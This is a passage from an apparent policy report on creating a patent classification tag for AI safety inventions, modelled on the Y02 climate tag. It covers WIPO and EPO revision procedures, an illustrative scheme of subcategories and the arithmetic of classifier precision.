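Studies that use the Y02 climate tag face the same selection problem, but it is probably less serious for hardware. A manufacturer can buy a rival's heat pump and take it apart, so secrecy offers less protection and infringement is easier to prove. A heat pump is also clearly a machine rather than an abstract idea, and a design may stay on sale for years.

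The polluting alternatives have the same characteristics. Electric motors and combustion engines are both physical products, and one carmaker may sell both. A change in patent fees or the company's legal strategy is likely to affect the two similarly, so the ratio between their propensities to patent stays about the same. Aghion and colleagues' comparison of clean and dirty car patents benefits from this similarity.

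Clean technology also has this problem to some extent. A battery maker can keep a manufacturing process secret even if rivals can examine the finished battery. If clean invention shifted from assembling devices toward materials and manufacturing methods, companies might patent a smaller share of it, and patent counts would fall behind the research.

The closest equivalent in AI would be to compare inventions that are equally visible to rivals, such as a chatbot's content filters and its writing tools. Companies would have similar reasons to patent both, so the trend in one relative to the other would be more reliable. But this comparison would cover only product features and leave out the training and monitoring methods that control of advanced AI is likely to depend on.

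## What a patent tag for AI safety would require

An official tag would save researchers from designing a new search for each study. Y02 was workable because governments had agreed on a goal, patents described the relevant features, examiners could write searches for them, companies patented much of the technology, and the EPO was willing to maintain the tag. AI safety only partly meets these conditions.

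### The conditions behind Y02

The notes to the Cooperative Patent Classification place Y02 within the framework of the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement, two treaties on limiting climate change. People still disagree about nuclear power and efficient gasoline engines, but they can measure emissions in tons. AI safety has no comparable treaty or unit of measurement. The closest thing to an agreed goal is a set of shared principles. *Exploring Patent Pools as a Regulatory Tool for Managing AI-Related Patents* (Kasap, 2026), a study for the Japan Patent Office, finds that Japan, the United States and the European Union regulate AI differently but are converging on the idea of human-centric, trustworthy AI. European standards bodies are also writing technical standards to accompany the EU's AI Act.

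A tag could borrow its definitions from those standards, although this would tilt it toward safety in the broad sense. The standards also let developers choose their own methods, according to people Kasap interviewed. An examiner would therefore learn from a standard what an invention should achieve, but not how it works.

A patent tag can be defined by purpose. Y02D, for example, includes only computing equipment meant to reduce its own energy use. A safety tag would need almost the same rule, covering inventions that make an AI system itself safer and excluding AI that makes something else safer. But showing that a chatbot deceives people less often is harder than measuring a processor's electricity use and reporting it in the patent.

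Examiners could write good searches for some parts of AI safety, such as explainable AI, but not for the control of advanced AI. They may no longer need such searches, because the EPO now uses AI to assign Y02 tags, and a similar system could learn to tag safety patents from labeled examples. Examiners would still have to agree on the labels. Under WIPO's *Guidelines for Revision of the IPC*, consistent classification requires "no doubt over the scope" of a category. Two specialists could easily disagree about whether a patent on training a chatbot from human feedback belongs under AI safety.

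Patent coverage is the condition that general-purpose AI meets least well, because OpenAI and Anthropic patent so little. Coverage is much better for cars, robots and chips.

Finally, a patent office would have to be willing to adopt and maintain the tag. The EPO already has the software and staff to maintain Y02, so another tag would cost it less than the first. But its experience with Y02 has also made it cautious about tags in general.

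### A failed plan for a universal tag

WIPO staff once suggested adding tags to the IPC that would have covered green technologies first and emerging technologies such as AI later, according to WIPO's *Report adopted by the Committee of Experts* (2018). The Committee of Experts, in which member countries decide on changes to the IPC, considered the matter urgent. It set up a group of 11 offices led by the EPO and asked them to minimize the work of reclassifying old patents.

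Five years later the EPO told the committee that a universal scheme was not feasible. WIPO's *Report adopted by the Committee of Experts* (2023) attributes this judgment to the office's experience with section Y, the part of the CPC that contains Y02, but gives no further reasons. China suggested a different scheme. WIPO's *Informe aprobado por el Comité de Expertos* (2024) records that other offices worried this scheme would disrupt established practice and their computer systems, and that the committee closed the project in March 2024. A narrower project on how the IPC presents its supplementary codes took its place.

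The EPO's judgment concerned a single scheme to cover all technologies that cut across fields. It doesn't rule out adding one new tag to the CPC, which already has a section Y.

In February 2026 the committee approved a more modest measure, a catalogue of new emerging technologies with 11 top-level categories, each linked to places in the IPC (WIPO, *Report adopted by the Committee of Experts*, 2026). The committee expects the catalogue to help with "early tagging" of these technologies and with deciding which parts of the IPC to revise next. WIPO may update it twice a year or more often, and will prepare a public version.

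The catalogue is not binding, and nobody has to add its categories to patents. Some offices worried about putting technologies in the wrong category without objective criteria. Others doubted that such criteria were worth much effort for a merely indicative list. Both concerns would apply even more to AI safety, which is a purpose, not a technology.

No office appears to have proposed a code or tag for AI safety. The committee's reports for 2018, 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2026 record no such proposal, but they contain only its conclusions and could omit informal suggestions. The closest idea is Kasap's proposal for a patent pool, in which owners license their patents together. The pool would offer small companies packages of patents on safety, security, robustness, human oversight and other aspects of trustworthy AI. Kasap found patents or applications for each of these aspects at the Japanese,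 European and US offices, which shows that a person can find such patents but not how many there are.

### How a new code is approved

The two classification systems have different procedures.

| | CPC | IPC |
|---|---|---|
| Who can propose a change | The EPO or the USPTO | Any member or observer |
| Who decides | Both offices, through a joint board | The Committee of Experts |
| What the proposer has to provide | A business case and the number of families to reclassify | Document counts, examples and a trial reclassification |
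| When changes take effect | Several dates each year | January 1 |

A change to the CPC starts with a proposal from the EPO or the USPTO, according to *7th EPO-USPTO CPC annual meeting with national offices* (Held, das Neves and colleagues, 2020). The two offices discuss its scope and approve a project, then draft the codes, test them, publish them and reclassify older documents. *CPC Revision, Maintenance and Definition Processes* (Iasevoli) explains that the joint board has to approve any change that requires reclassification, because reclassifying documents takes staff time. The offices set priorities in a multi-year plan and split the work equally. A researcher or charity that wanted a safety tag would therefore have to persuade one of the two offices to propose it.

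More parties can propose a change to the IPC. Under WIPO's *IPC Revision Policy and Procedure*, joint projects from the five largest offices (China, Europe, Japan, South Korea and the United States) enter the program automatically. Anyone else's request goes to the committee, which checks whether the change is needed and whether offices have the resources to reclassify. A working group then settles the details before the committee gives final approval. The document is an older one, and its thresholds may have changed.

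Under the policy, new groups should average 50 to 100 patent families, though the committee can make exceptions. If 2,175 AI families a year concerned safety, five categories would easily meet that standard. If 50 families a year concerned the control of advanced AI, they would barely justify one group at first.

Another question under the policy is whether a different tool, such as a specialized database, could meet the same need. This makes it harder to justify a tag intended mainly for government statistics, since both systems exist primarily for searching. According to WIPO, examiners' needs usually drive CPC revisions, so a proposer could cite the finding by Hötte and colleagues that US examiners first cited patents sooner if the patents had green tags. A research group could also start by publishing its own database of safety patents, which would provide the examples and counts that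 a formal proposal needs.

The committee's reorganization of semiconductor codes gives some idea of how long a new tag would take. An expert group led by the EPO launched its first four formal projects at the end of 2021, according to WIPO's *Report adopted by the Committee of Experts* (2022), and the first new codes took effect in January 2023. The committee closed the effort only in 2026 and called its length exceptional. A single tag would be a far smaller change. Since section Y exists only in the CPC, the EPO and the USPTO could probably add one without changing the IPC. When a change does affect both systems, the two offices first take it to the five-office group, and it takes effect on the January 1 after its adoption, according to EPO's *Annual meetings* (2026). Adding the tag might take a year or two once the offices had agreed on a definition, but reaching that agreement could take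 much longer.

### An illustrative scheme

The scheme below is only an illustration. Specialists would have to test and revise its wording on real patents.

A patent would qualify for any of the tags only if it described a way in which an AI system could fail, mislead people or be misused, and at least one of its claims included a step or component that addresses the problem. As with Y02, the tags would supplement the ordinary codes, and one invention could have several tags.

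| Subcategory | What it would include | Borderline case | Suggested decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Ways to show how a model reaches its outputs, so that someone can check them | A tool that finds which parts of a network matter so that a developer can delete the rest | Exclude if the only aim is a smaller network |
| Resistance to misuse | Ways to stop people from tampering with a model or using it to cause harm | An invisible watermark in AI-generated images | Include if it exposes fakes; exclude if it only protects copyright |
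| Monitoring | Ways to detect unsafe behavior while a system is running | An alert that a sales forecast has become less accurate | Exclude unless the patent describes a resulting danger |
| Safe shutdown | Ways for a person or separate device to stop or limit an AI system | An emergency stop button on a factory robot | Include if it overrides a learned controller; exclude if the robot repeats fixed movements |
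| Evaluation | Tests for dangerous abilities or failures | A simulator that creates rare road hazards for a driverless car | Include if a claim covers safety testing; exclude if the claims cover only training |

The deception monitor from the earlier comparisons would get two tags, one for monitoring and one for safe shutdown, because it also stops the model. The hostile-prompt tester would be tagged as evaluation. Each patent family would count once in a total, however many tags it had.

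None of the five subcategories covers training that gives a model safer goals in general. Examiners would find these methods especially hard to label, because a company can use the same steps to make a chatbot more useful. Excluding them would make the tag more consistent but leave out much of what researchers mean by alignment. A sixth subcategory could include them if the offices accepted more disagreement about what belongs in it.

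A second set of codes could record the kind of system the invention protects, such as a general-purpose model, a vehicle, a robot, a medical device or a chip. Researchers could then study general-purpose AI separately from products with narrower uses.

### The accuracy problem

Suppose that 0.5% of the roughly 435,000 AI patent families WIPO counted for 2025, or 2,175, are relevant to safety. A classifier with 90% recall would find about 1,958 of them. If it also wrongly flagged 2% of the other 432,825 families, it would add about 8,657 irrelevant ones, and its precision would be only 18%.

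If *b* is the share of families that concern safety, *r* is recall and *f* is the share of other families that the classifier wrongly flags, then:

**precision = r·b ÷ (r·b + f·(1 − b))**

The next table keeps recall at 90% and changes only the rate of false flags.

| Other families wrongly flagged | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1,958 | 8,657 | 18% |
| 0.5% | 1,958 | 2,164 | 47% |
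| 0.1% | 1,958 | 433 | 82% |
| 0.05% | 1,958 | 216 | 90% |

To reach 90% precision, the classifier can wrongly flag only about one irrelevant family in 2,000. The USPTO's original AI networks wrongly flagged 6.7% of the non-AI documents in their test.

False flags can also hide a trend. Suppose the number of safety families doubles to 4,350 while the total number of AI families, the recall and the 2% false-flag rate stay the same. The classifier then flags 12,528 families instead of 10,615, an increase of only 18%.

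### Language models with human checks

A language model could read the claims and description of every AI patent family, which no patent office could afford to have people do. It would easily exclude a patent on a safety helmet detector, since the detector does not make AI safer.

Reviewers could then check every family the model flagged. At ten minutes each, the 10,615 families would take about 1,770 hours, or roughly a year of full-time work for one person. If the reviewers kept 95% of the relevant families and wrongly accepted 2% of the others, precision would rise from 18% to 91%, while overall recall would fall only from 90% to about 86%. That would meet the target, which the classifier could not do alone.

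This result depends heavily on the reviewers' accuracy. If they wrongly accepted 10% of the irrelevant families instead of 2%, precision would be 68%. The three people who reviewed the USPTO's newer AI labels accepted between 20% and 59% of the documents they read, so disagreement on this scale is realistic. The language model would also have removed the easy cases already, leaving reviewers with mostly difficult ones.

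Clear rules for borderline cases would matter more than further gains in a language model's reading ability. Suppose that 1% of AI families, or 4,350, are borderline cases that a strict definition excludes. A model that accepted half of these and made no other false flags would wrongly include 2,175 families and have a precision of 47%. To reach 90%, it could accept only about 5% of the borderline cases.

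Offices could measure precision with fairly little work. A random sample of 400 flagged families would give an estimate within about three percentage points if true precision was 90%. Recall would be much harder to measure. With the 2% classifier, about 218 safety families would remain among more than 424,000 unflagged ones, so a person would have to read nearly 2,000 at random, on average, to find one. Checking more of the families that the classifier almost flagged would help, but could still miss safety inventions described in unexpected terms.

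At the 2026 meeting, the EPO said that examiners oversee its AI-supported Y02 tagging. Committee members also insisted that people keep a central role in classification, so using a language model with human checks would fit current policy. Japan is developing a system that generates search terms for patents automatically, partly to adapt quickly to new technologies. Systems like this could make official tags less necessary for searching, but statistics would still need a fixed definition, because counts are hard to compare over time if the software changes its categories every year.

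### Objections to a tag

Methods that serve both safety and capability would be hard to classify. A tag that included all of them could cover most work on reliability and training, while one that excluded them would miss some of the most important safety methods. The offices could mark these inventions as dual-purpose, much as Aghion and colleagues examined fuel-saving engines separately as "grey." Researchers could then show the uncertainty by reporting a range, with and without the dual-purpose patents, though examiners would still have to decide which patents belonged in that group.

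Applicants might also relabel their inventions if the tag brought subsidies, faster examination or favorable publicity. They would not assign the tag themselves, but they write the text that examiners and software read, and adding a paragraph about safety takes almost no effort. Requiring a safety step in a claim would help only a little, because an applicant can leave the main claim unchanged and add the step in a dependent claim, which covers a more specific version of the invention.

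A stricter rule would require the safety step in every independent claim, meaning every claim that stands by itself. False labeling would then narrow the applicant's patent, because a rival could avoid infringement by leaving out the safety step. But the rule would exclude genuine safety inventions whose applicants had claimed the method more broadly. A simpler safeguard against false labeling would be to use the tag only for statistics and judge subsidy applications separately.

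Rewarding only granted patents would not be a reliable safeguard either. People Kasap interviewed suggested that patent offices may be too favorable to AI applications, and early evidence indicates that AI patents are invalidated more often than others. In addition, examiners decide whether an invention is new and non-obvious, not whether it makes an AI system safer in practice.

Even if applicants were honest, the tag might mostly measure product safety. Suppose that 2,000 of the 2,175 safety families concern vehicles, robots and medical devices, and 175 concern general-purpose AI. If the first group grew by 10% and the second fell by half, the total would still rise by about 5%. An official could then report progress in a year when patenting on the safety of general-purpose AI had halved. Codes for the kind of system would prevent this mistake, as long as people used them and didn't quote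 only the total.

### Where a tag could still help

A tag would be most useful for physical products, which patents cover relatively well. Kasap collected real incidents in which automated vehicles and AI medical devices behaved unsafely or gave biased results, then looked for patents that addressed the risks. Kasap concluded that existing AI patents are varied enough to deal with emerging risks in both areas. A tag would let a regulator repeat this exercise every year and see, for example, whether patents on detecting sensor failures increased after a series of crashes. It would not show whether the inventions worked or whether carmakers had installed them.

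Robotics would be a good field for testing the definition. A robot patent may describe a physical danger, such as an arm hitting a worker, and a mechanism that prevents it. Reviewers would mainly have to check whether the robot uses AI and whether the mechanism guards against that AI's mistakes. They could answer these questions more consistently than the question of whether a training method gives a chatbot better goals.

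Chip security is closer to the control of advanced AI. Possible inventions include hardware that keeps a model's weights encrypted while the model runs, or a chip that blocks altered software. Patents probably cover such devices better than they cover safety methods inside a language model. A tag could separate these devices from other computer security inventions, but only if the patent described protecting an AI system, since the same chip might also protect a bank's customer records.
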